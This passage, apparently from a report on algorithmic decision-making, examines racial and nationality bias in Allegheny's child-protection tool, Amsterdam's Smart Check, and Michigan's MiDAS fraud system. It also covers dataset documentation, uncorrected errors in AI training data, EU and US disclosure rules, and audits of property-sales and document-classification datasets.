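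In Allegheny, unlike in Rotterdam, researchers can compare the tool with people who had access to the same records. Before 2016, hotline staff could look up a family in the county's database but had little guidance on how to use what they found. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to send the case to investigation. Before the tool was introduced, staff sent calls about Black children to investigation 11 percentage points more often than calls about white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. In the simplest version of the analysis, the investigation rate hardly changed for white families and fell by about 4 points for Black families.

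The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48%. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in those years, Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared these calls with abuse allegations, which the tool could not affect, and got similar results. Judged by later removals, which are again the county's own decisions, wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed calls both became less common for Black and white children.

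Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so a replication by others would be valuable. Allegheny County's own summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives a larger reduction in the removal gap, 73%, but it counts only families the county investigated. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), an earlier study the county commissioned, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince judged the decision to close a call by whether anyone called again within two months, so a neglected child whom nobody reported again would count as a success.

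This finding is compatible with another study that seems to contradict it. The ACLU's audit reports that Cheng and colleagues found hotline staff reduced the racial gap that would have resulted from following the tool strictly, a result reflected in the title of GroupLens' 2022 account of the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Staff using the tool produced a narrower gap than staff without it, and a narrower gap than the tool alone would have produced.

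Staff do not always follow the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an earlier study of a period when a technical fault displayed wrong scores, which found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) used the same fault to examine whether experienced workers were better at compensating for it. A wrong score may therefore never affect a family, and a claim that one harmed a family also needs evidence about the screener's decision.

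Current evidence does not support the claim that the tool made things worse for Black families as a group than human readers would have. The tool does look worse when compared with one using a sound record, because a version without the probation data would have spared some families with almost no loss of accuracy. An individual family could still have a good case, for instance if an old jail record led to an investigation of a call that staff would otherwise have dismissed. No published study follows such a family.

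### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do better than Rotterdam. Its model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for a closer look. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones and no bias against vulnerable groups. Smart Check used only 15 inputs, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and was a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city also answered Lighthouse Reports' request for documents at once.

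The training data still came from past investigations, as in Rotterdam. Caseworkers had marked more than half of these applications as worth investigating, while the normal process flagged about 7% of the people it covered. The city acknowledged that the marking was open to subjective interpretation.

Before relying on the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

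| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and about 47% of Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. As long as those shares differ, narrowing the gap on one measure will usually widen it on another. The shares depend on the judgement of the staff who did the marking, so they may include the bias the city was trying to remove.

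Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. To do this, it reweighted the training examples. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among harmless applications. On the test data, this removed most of the gap by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

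From June to August 2023 the model screened real applications. (The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register dates the pilot from April to July.) The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but they were about as likely to find something as under the old process. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

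The city had set the threshold for flagging using data with far too many suspicious cases, so a higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The pilot was short, so chance may explain part of it, and the applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test.

During those three months, the city investigated some people who had done nothing wrong because of decisions that followed the model. It is unknown whether they were worse off than they would have been without the model. In the earlier test, the city could compare the model with its caseworkers, who also made biased mistakes, wrongly investigating women more often than men. In the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make this comparison once the flags had consequences.

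### Michigan's MiDAS

The best-documented of the five harms involves a system that was not trained on data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It could then determine that the claimant had committed fraud, stop benefits and begin collecting money, all without a human decision.

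The MiDAS software followed written rules. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and ran on "logic trees". The agency supplied these trees, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. One branch treated claimants who did not answer in time (10 days online, 14 on paper) as having deliberately lied. Another classed the case as intentional fraud if claimants ticked certain answers, even if they also stated that the mistake was unintentional.

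The false fraud findings in that case came from rules rather than learned patterns. The state also bought fraud analytics from the software company SAS, but the District Court found that this was a separate project, which searched for signs that the agency itself had defined as suspicious and only raised alerts for investigators. The project went live on 11 June 2015, after the agency had made its fraud findings against all five plaintiffs, and the court dismissed SAS from the case.

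The records still played a part. An earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, describes how MiDAS spread an employer's quarterly total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. The software assigns her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, which makes her eight truthful reports look false. The quarterly total was adequate for the employer's purposes, and the mismatch arose because MiDAS used it where weekly amounts were needed.

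The weekly figures from a claimant and her employer could also conflict. Northern Express (2025), a Michigan newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned in each week. MiDAS classified the case as fraud, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

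The agency claimed $7,095 in overpaid benefits from Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered an online questionnaire, plus a penalty of $28,380. It sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she had left, then took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk's case was not clear-cut, since she admitted reporting a wrong amount, though she called it a mistake, and later signed a settlement admitting fraud.

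The state's own review provides a comparison that is missing elsewhere. According to the Small Business Association of Michigan, the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in an earlier review of computer-made findings. The computer-only and investigator-handled cases may have differed in difficulty, but the 41-point gap suggests that having a person read the file prevented many false findings. The 44% reversal rate is also alarming. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the software, which may partly explain it.

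MiDAS therefore meets every premise except the second, because no model learned a defect from training data. The harm can be traced to the people who wrote the rules and to records that did not suit those rules. Anyone could read the rules, and the agency could re-examine each file under a better standard. A learned model with 500 trees has no comparable list of reasons.

Even so, the claimants did not win on every point. Lawson held that the injuries were "fairly traceable" to the contractors, but noted that this test only decides whether a plaintiff may sue and is weaker than the test for liability. In a later opinion in the same case, the court reported that the US Department of Labor had found in November 2015 that the automated findings broke federal rules. The state agency had switched them off that August. One official testified that the agency had ignored recommendations against the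 fraud logic trees. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeal court ruled for the two supervisors still in the case, because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) cites a news report of a $20 million settlement for people falsely accused of unemployment fraud.

### The comparison that is usually missing

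In Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Allegheny, the label recorded what the institution had concluded or done. In Rotterdam investigators had found a breach, in Amsterdam caseworkers had thought an application suspicious, and in Allegheny the county had removed a child. In those three places and in the childcare benefits office, staff used the models mainly to choose whom to examine, and people made the later decisions. A model therefore contributes to a harm by changing someone's chance of being examined. Families can rarely see this change, because a letter announcing an investigation looks the same whether a model, a tip or a random draw prompted it.

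The first four premises are difficult to establish, but an investigator with access can inspect training data for skewed selection, change one input at a time as the journalists did in Rotterdam, and match scores to investigations and losses. The comparison with a sound record or a human reader is the hardest to make because it concerns a decision that nobody made. The institution does not learn what it would have found among the people the model passed over, just as the bail study had no data on whether jailed defendants would have returned to court.

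An institution can collect the missing evidence while it is using a model. It can have caseworkers decide a share of cases without seeing the score, which Amsterdam gave up in its pilot. It can also investigate some people at random. If about 21% of people break a rule, as in Rotterdam's random sample, roughly 255 random cases per group are enough to estimate the group's true rate to within five percentage points. With such estimates, Rotterdam could have tested whether people with poor Dutch really broke the rules more often. Random checks subject innocent people to investigation, but the city was already carrying them out.

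For most systems, outsiders cannot establish even the first premise. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries over two years. Only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiation, and it refused to release the training data. The journalists got the data only because officials had left it in the source code of some charts, as The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) recounts. This was six years after the city first used the model. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own model for bias, so even the agency had no results.

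When the data are secret, a claimant who suspects that a model singled her out cannot show that it learned a defect in the records. An agency that has kept no comparison of its caseworkers' decisions with the model's also cannot show that they would have chosen her too. Allegheny released its data to critics and to the tool's own developers, so there is now evidence that the probation records raise some families' scores for little gain, and that the racial gap narrowed after the tool was introduced.

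Privacy law is an obstacle to releasing welfare or child protection files, but Amsterdam found a way around part of it. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This arrangement requires outsiders to trust the city's figures and developers to keep good records, and Amsterdam could no longer reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets.

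## Documenting where the data came from

Amsterdam's lost split between training and test data was a gap in provenance, the history of a dataset: who recorded it, why, by what rules, and what people or software later changed. Provenance is separate from quality. If a hospital shares a file of diabetes diagnoses with a truthful note that two of its clinics missed 40% of cases, the file has a clear history but poor labels. A file with no history may be accurate enough for some purposes, but a developer cannot tell which.

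Documenting where data came from helps people judge its quality because they know where to look for problems. A hospital that knew Epic had taken the labels for its first sepsis model from billing codes could have tested whether this caused problems before relying on the model's alerts.

### Questions for the people who made the dataset

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating limits and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for training data. Their questions run from the reason for making a dataset to its upkeep. Those that matter most for administrative records are, in paraphrase:

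- For what purpose did somebody create the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Did someone observe the data directly, did the people concerned report them, or did software infer them? Did anyone check them?
- What information is missing from individual cases, and why?
- What errors, noise or repetitions does the dataset contain?
- Did the makers keep the raw data as well as the cleaned version?
- For which tasks should nobody use the dataset?
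- Is there a list of corrections, and how will users hear of updates?

For administrative records, the first question needs two answers. The clinic wrote the notes for one purpose, and the developer compiled them for another.

Gebru and colleagues want people, not software, to write the answers in a datasheet, because the work should make them think about what they have collected. Writing a datasheet can also reveal faults in the data. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who found several thousand duplicated books in BookCorpus, a collection used to train language models, when they wrote a datasheet for it. Gebru and colleagues spread the legal and ethical questions across the other sections because product teams at technology companies tended to avoid them when they were grouped in one section.

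A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. Gebru and colleagues did not intend it to provide provenance in the stricter sense that database specialists use, where software can trace an entry back through every change. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues adapted the questions for health data after interviewing 21 specialists. The interviewees complained most about scattered or missing descriptions, unclear labels, and not knowing which patients a dataset covered. One could not tell whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the gender a patient had stated. The adapted form, Healthsheet, therefore covers what changed between versions, who assigned a patient's ethnicity, and whether the collection method excluded anyone, as a phone app may exclude people with a tremor. Its longest set of questions is about labels. If the label is a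 stand-in, the dataset's makers should give the definition they used and the share of cases with a firmer label, such as a biopsy for cancer. If people assigned the labels, the makers should report how many labellers there were, what guidelines they followed and how often they agreed.

The team then tried to complete the form for three public datasets made by others. One of the hardest questions was how staff had obtained the data. MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, is better documented than most, but the team could not find out how staff had obtained the values in some fields. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether a monitor produced a reading or a nurse copied it from the day before.

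STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* (2023) is a longer list from an international group. It has 29 items, of which 18 concern documentation and 11 concern the use of data. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, report that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and that an item needed 70% of the votes at a final meeting. Under these recommendations, the makers of a dataset should describe:

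- the event or setting in which the data arose, including how the health system gets its money;
- changes over time in medical practice or in methods of recording;
- how much is missing, why, and whether the gaps differ between groups;
- which labels carry a high risk of bias, such as stand-ins.

With the payment details, a developer would have known to be wary of the British and Dutch blood pressure readings, which differ because the payment schemes did. Developers should report how a dataset's original purpose differs from their own. Dataset makers who lack some of the information should say so, and Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat the missing information as a limitation of the dataset.

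### The entries for one emergency call log

Nobody designed these forms for call logs, but the same questions apply. Suppose an emergency control room gives its log to a developer who wants to forecast where people will need ambulances. For an invented county, the documentation might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Original purpose | Staff use the log to send crews. Managers also use it to report response times, which affect the service's budget. |
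| Who codes the calls | The call-taker picks one of 60 incident types while the caller is talking. The crew can change it after the visit. |
| Times | The time is the moment the call-taker opened the form. Nobody records when the incident began. |
| Rule changes | Since 1 March 2023, call-takers have filed breathing trouble with chest pain under "heart". Before that, they filed it under "breathing". |
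| Never logged | Callers who hang up before anyone answers; calls that the neighbouring county takes; incidents that nobody reports. |
| Duplicates | Call-takers link repeat calls about one incident by hand, and miss some when the room is busy. The file contains every call and its link. |
| Corrections | The crew's code replaces the call-taker's. The system has kept the old code only since 2024. |
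| Removed before release | Names, phone numbers, free text and all calls about sexual assault. |
| Unsuitable uses | Comparing how much illness or crime districts have, unless someone first estimates how much goes unreported. |
| Version and contact | File of 1 July 2026, covering 2019 to 2025. A named data officer sends users a list of later corrections. |

Suppose a call room files 1,000 calls a month under "breathing", then in March 2023 starts filing the 300 that mention chest pain under a different code. The "breathing" count drops to 700, although callers' health hasn't changed. A model trained on records from before and after that date would learn that breathing trouble had become rarer. A developer who knows the date can combine the two codes for the whole period.

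A developer who counts calls will treat a motorway crash with 40 callers as 40 incidents. Deleting the repeat calls would fix the count, but users could no longer use those calls to estimate under-reporting. The county should therefore release every call with a link to its incident and let each user decide whether to remove the repeats.

The entry on corrections matters if the developer later wants software that judges how urgent a call is. Many of the codes reflect what the crew found on arrival, which nobody knows while the caller is on the line. A model tested against those codes would be compared with the crew's judgement, and a model that took them as input would seem more accurate than it could be in use. For calls before 2024, the developer cannot separate the crew's codes from the call-taker's. The developer could not recover all these facts from the log alone, because most are known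 only to the control-room staff.

### Corrections that do not reach the copies

When an office corrects a record, copies others made earlier keep the old version. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often training data contain these outdated versions. The study used official publications, including European Union laws, rather than administrative records. Unlike clinical notes, these publications have a public list of mistakes with the correct wording for each.

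When the EU finds an error in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct wording, but leaves the original publication unchanged. EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, contains laws as first published. Gracia searched its French, Italian and English texts for passages that a corrigendum had replaced. The search could tell the two wordings apart for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset had the erroneous wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%).

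Many corrections were trivial. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. For example, the French version of one directive sets a one-year minimum for keeping certain records, when the correct minimum is two years.

Gracia also looked at three other collections:

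- In FineWeb-2, a huge set of web pages, at least 124 of 1,764 corrected passages from EU law (7.0%) still appeared in their erroneous form.
- In a sample of FineWeb, its English-language relative, the same was true of 60 of 2,321 errors in internet technical standards (2.6%). Under a stricter rule for dating the corrections, only two remained.
- peS2o, a set of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted, roughly a third of those Gracia searched for. In a sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

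Five language models then each answered 59 questions about serious errors without access to any documents. Most of the 295 answers matched neither the erroneous version nor the correct one. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, so the models may have done no better than guessing.

Gracia next showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. A model can't easily tell which retention period is right from the wording alone, because the wrong one reads just as smoothly. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the five models together chose correctly 93% of the time,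 and the four larger ones 99% to 100%.

The labelled test was easy because the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label showed which one. Gracia tested labels only in prompts. A label in the training data might not have the same effect, since the model would have to learn to link the label to the passage and recall that link later.

The study also did not show that the errors in these datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia had predicted that a model trained on legal texts would prefer the erroneous wording at least 5 percentage points more often than the model it was built from. In 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model preferred the error in 53.0% and the original model in 54.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Gracia asked no questions about passages that had never needed correction, so the results don't show how often these models get EU law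 wrong in general. Gracia chose models that were available locally or from a French host, and stronger ones may do better.

Gracia worked alone, and Anthropic's AI model Claude did the reading, classifying and judging. A lawyer was supposed to review the severity ratings, but ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed them instead and could see the earlier ratings. The only human reviewer, a law student, checked the published legal examples and a few other items. Six control checks failed, including the first check of the search behind the 95.5% figure. After Gracia changed the search rule, it passed on a new sample. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. The 95.5% figure is still fairly believable, because it rests mainly on matching text and Gracia published the scripts and data. The severity ratings depend much more on Claude's judgement.

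Records about individuals raise the same problem. A patient may get a wrong diagnosis removed from a file after the hospital has shared a copy. A court may expunge a criminal case, which removes it from the record, or seal it, which closes it to the public. Champaign County, Illinois, withholds both kinds of case from the public, but this does not affect copies made before the court's order. Abrams and Sanfilippo describe two companies that hold such data. Thomson Reuters draws on public records for its CLEAR database, and LexisNexis has a contract to supply US immigration authorities with data that includes court records. Abrams and Sanfilippo did not examine whether expunged cases remain in either company's files, so the size of the problem is unknown.

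The EU can publish its corrections, but a court that published a list of expunged cases would defeat the purpose of expunging them. A developer who knows the source and date of a copy can instead download the court's current file at intervals and delete every case that no longer appears in it. Some of these cases will have disappeared for other reasons, but losing a few valid ones does little harm. The developer would also have to retrain any model that had already trained on a deleted case, because deleting the case from the dataset does not change the model.

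### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include software that sorts emergency calls or assesses claims for public benefits. Developers must have suitable practices for handling their data, covering how they collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. For example, a developer who used spending as a label would have to state that it stands for illness. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

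The wording on original purpose covers only personal data, so a fully anonymised call log may fall outside it, even though anonymising the log does not remove the purpose's effect on the coding. Developers must keep the technical documentation ready for the authorities but do not have to publish it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

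The Act separately requires companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary follows a European Commission template and covers the main data collections and the websites that supplied the most text. It could show that a company had used EurlexResources, but it would not show that the dataset lacked the corrections.

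*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post, explains that since January 2025 the United States has required certified medical-records software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification scheme, removed the requirement in a rule it completed in October 2026, which takes effect on 28 December.

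According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), ONC first wanted to drop 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria. It dropped only 14 in the end, but still ended the disclosures, often called model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination.

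Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. That is a good answer to ONC's first argument, because a committee choosing between two products can use the fact that a model learned from billing codes, even if a nurse on a night shift cannot. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review.

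The argument from cost is harder to assess because the savings estimate in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) covers the whole rule, not the cards alone. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals will probably have less bargaining power than large ones.

### Costs, gaps and weak enforcement

Documentation is voluntary where no law requires it, and few people write it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues reported in 2022 that 574 publications had cited the datasheets proposal, but only a few had produced a datasheet. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations and treats them as a sign of popularity, but citing the proposal takes much less work than writing a datasheet.

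Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets always take time and can expose an organisation to legal risk. One of the specialists Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed imagined someone with an odd dataset wanting to "bury it". Another thought people would need a reward or a penalty to document their data. A third said that publications count for more than shared data in academic careers, so researchers gain little from documenting a dataset well.

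Laws and Cockburn (2025) make a similar point in *Data Fit for Health Equity* about the STANDING Together recommendations, which Laws helped to write. Following them in full may be expensive for health systems already short of money, and few tools exist to help. Regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, but organisations are free to ignore them.

*AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed little about their training data before the EU required them to summarise it. The study began with 135 incidents from 2022 to early 2024 in a public database of AI failures and controversies, which involved 54 distinct systems that the researchers could study. They could not identify the underlying model for 29 of these, so they could not look for its data. They checked the other 25 for ten kinds of information, such as the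 size, sources and creators of the data. The average score was two out of ten, and nine models scored zero. Developers disclosed significant information about sources for only about a quarter of the models.

One researcher coded the models from public documents without asking the companies, and may have missed some information. Most of the 25 models were chatbots or image generators. Only a few, such as nH Predict, a model for insurance decisions, resembled the systems that hospitals and benefit offices use. The study is therefore better evidence about technology companies in those years than about models trained on administrative records.

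Organisations can enforce documentation by blocking undocumented data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry, its catalogue of approved data, without a datasheet. Developers then have to document a dataset before they can use it, when they have most reason to do the work. But this rule only ensures that a datasheet exists, and a hurried developer can fill one with vague answers.

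Documentation also takes less work if people write it when the data are recorded. A control-room manager can note a new coding rule in a minute on the day it starts, but ten years later a developer would have to find someone who remembers it. Abrams and Sanfilippo found that court data released by Winnebago County, Illinois, were well structured and annotated, while Cook County left optional description fields empty, which made its larger collection hard to use. If Berg and Goorman are right that information takes more work the more varied its uses, no county can write notes that serve every future user, but dates, coding rules and known gaps are useful to almost all of them.

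The benefit of documentation is harder to measure than the work it takes. The case for datasheets rests mostly on reasoning and on examples like BookCorpus. Gracia's test of labels is a rare experiment in which information about the data's origin changed how models behaved. Documentation is also limited to what its writers know, so a developer who buys records from a data broker cannot describe processing that the broker keeps secret.

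## Auditing a dataset against its source

When a broker keeps its processing secret, a buyer can sometimes still measure the results by comparing the broker's records with the public records behind them. This is a dataset audit, a check of a dataset against its source or an independent reference to measure error and coverage. It has four parts:

- The reference is the set of records that the auditor treats as correct.
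- The matching rule determines which entry in the dataset belongs to which entry in the reference.
- The accuracy measure describes how often matched entries disagree, for example the share of prices that are more than 5% off.
- The coverage measure is the share of reference entries that have a match in the dataset.

An audit of a model's outputs, unlike an audit of a dataset, usually assumes the dataset is correct. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), for instance, compares a program's forecasts of reoffending with a column in a public file that marks who reoffended. If the file contains the wrong people, some of the results will be wrong even though the calculations are right.

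### Two property brokers and one county

*Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) audited sales data from Cotality and ATTOM against the sales data that Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, publishes online. The two American firms gather property records from local offices and sell them to researchers, lenders and governments. Both also supply software that counties can use to value homes for taxation. The audit covered 153,044 arm's-length sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2021. In an arm's-length sale, the buyer and seller act independently, so the price should reflect the market.

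The team paired sales by street number, street name and year, then dropped pairs whose addresses were too dissimilar or whose sale dates were more than three months apart.

| | ATTOM | Cotality |
|---|---|---|
| County sales with a match | 87.8% | 84.7% |
| Matched sales with a price more than 5% off | 1,976 (1.5%) | 1,919 (1.5%) |
| Wrong prices at about two thirds of the county's price | 56% | 63% |
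| Unmatched sales that were absent from the broker's file | 37% | 56% |
| Unmatched sales that the broker had classified differently, for example as a foreclosure | 50% | 32% |

A loose matching rule pairs unrelated sales and so exaggerates the price errors, while a strict one discards real matches and exaggerates the gaps. When Smith and colleagues tightened their rule, ATTOM's match rate fell from 87.8% to 83.6%. Of the 6,546 pairs they lost, 1.7% had wrong prices, about the same as among the rest. If those pairs had joined different houses, most of the prices would have disagreed, so the looser rule was better.

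Most of the wrong prices were simple fractions or multiples of the right ones. One of the brokers told the team that when a county record lacks a price, the firm may calculate it from the transfer tax, which is usually a fixed percentage of the sale price. If the tax on a sale is $3,000 and the town's rate is 1.0%, the price was $300,000. A broker who assumes a rate of 1.5% will calculate $200,000, two thirds of the actual price. Cook County has 75 municipalities that set their own rates, so it is easy to use the wrong one.

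Some towns also split the tax between buyer and seller. If the buyer owes 1.0% and the seller 0.5%, a broker who divides the buyer's $3,000 by the seller's rate gets $600,000, double the price. This explanation fits the pattern well, but Smith and colleagues could not confirm it without the brokers' records of how they set each price.

Summary figures did not reveal the errors. The median price was $270,000 in the county's data, $275,000 in ATTOM's and $280,000 in Cotality's, and the overall distributions looked almost the same. Removing extreme values would not catch a $300,000 house recorded at $200,000, because $200,000 is still an ordinary price.

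A developer who bought both files and compared them would have caught at most about a quarter of ATTOM's errors. Both brokers had the wrong price for the same 1,512 sales, and in 99.8% of these they gave the same wrong price. The most likely reason for the shared errors is that the US Federal Trade Commission required Cotality to share data with ATTOM under a competition settlement, though the firms may also use similar methods.

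### What the errors did to a measure of tax fairness

Researchers use such data to study whether property tax is regressive, meaning that owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value. A common measure, the price-related differential, divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. If a county assesses a $100,000 home at $12,000 and a $500,000 home at $40,000, the ratios are 12% and 8%, which average 10%. Total assessments are $52,000 on $600,000 of property, or 8.7%. Dividing 10 by 8.7 gives 1.15, and any figure above 1 means that cheap homes bear more than their share of the tax.

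If a broker records the expensive home at two thirds of its price, $333,333, its assessment becomes 12% of the recorded price, the same as the cheap home's. The measure falls to exactly 1, and the data no longer show the unfairness. If the broker had made the same mistake with the cheap home instead, the measure would have risen to 1.42.

In the real data for 2018, the measure was 0.046 too low in Cotality's file and 0.026 too high in ATTOM's. The professional standard for assessors accepts values from 0.98 to 1.03, so Cotality's error was nearly as large as the width of the accepted range. About 95% of that error came from differences between the sales in Cotality's file and those in the county's data. Cotality's file probably lacks many of the cheapest homes, since its 1st-percentile sale price was $45,000, compared with about $27,000 in the county's data. Wrong prices mattered more in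 ATTOM's 2020 file, where they affected 3.7% of matched sales and accounted for about two thirds of the error in the measure.

Smith and colleagues did not train a valuation model on the data, so the effect on AI is inferred. If the brokers applied the wrong towns' tax rates, the errors would be systematic, clustering in particular towns. A model trained on those prices would learn to undervalue homes there.

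The team found similar price errors in New York and Philadelphia, though many in those cities looked like an extra or missing zero. It matched only about 70% of New York sales, but this rate is a poor measure of coverage because the city's data lacked some of the fields it had used in Cook County.

### What a sample can find

Few auditors can compare every record with a source, and a small sample can miss errors. If 1.5% of records are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 22% chance (0.985^100) of containing no errors. At an error rate of 3%, about one such sample in 20 would contain none, so 3% is roughly the highest rate that a clean sample of 100 leaves plausible. Rosen and Culotta's check of 100 court entries found no wrong labels, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%.

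If 1.5% of a dataset's records contain errors, a sample of 300 has only about a 1% chance of including none of them. Estimating that error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 2,300 records.

The calculation assumes that the auditor samples from the whole dataset. ATTOM's price errors affected 3.7% of matched sales in 2020 but only 0.16% in 2021. An auditor who took 100 sales from 2021 alone would have an 85% chance of finding none of these errors. Sampling each year separately avoids this. A datasheet that lists changes in processing would help an auditor choose other ways to divide the data.

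Sampling from the dataset also cannot reveal records that are missing from it. To measure coverage, the auditor has to sample the source and look for each record in the dataset. The sample can be much smaller when the gaps are large. Of 100 sales drawn from Cook County's list, about 12 would have no match in ATTOM's file.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a rare full review. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies, which became public through lawsuits. Developers use it to train and test software that sorts documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages had given a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points too low,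 a small gap, but larger than chance would explain. The reviewers may have become better at spotting errors with practice.

Automated checks did much worse. Software that flags a label when a model trained on the same data predicts a different one caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels in the test pages. This method works when mistakes are scattered, but here they followed a pattern. Of the "letters" that the reviewers relabelled, 84% were memos, and a model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters learns to make the same mistake.

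Larson and Leach also argue that an auditor should start by asking how the collection was assembled. Lawyers had ordered identification codes stamped on the pages, and software given only features of those codes could identify the document type 69% of the time. Many pages had been scanned into the collection more than once, which helps explain why 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. A model can classify such a test page by matching it to a memorized training page. Checking the labels alone would not reveal these faults.

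### Checking the reference

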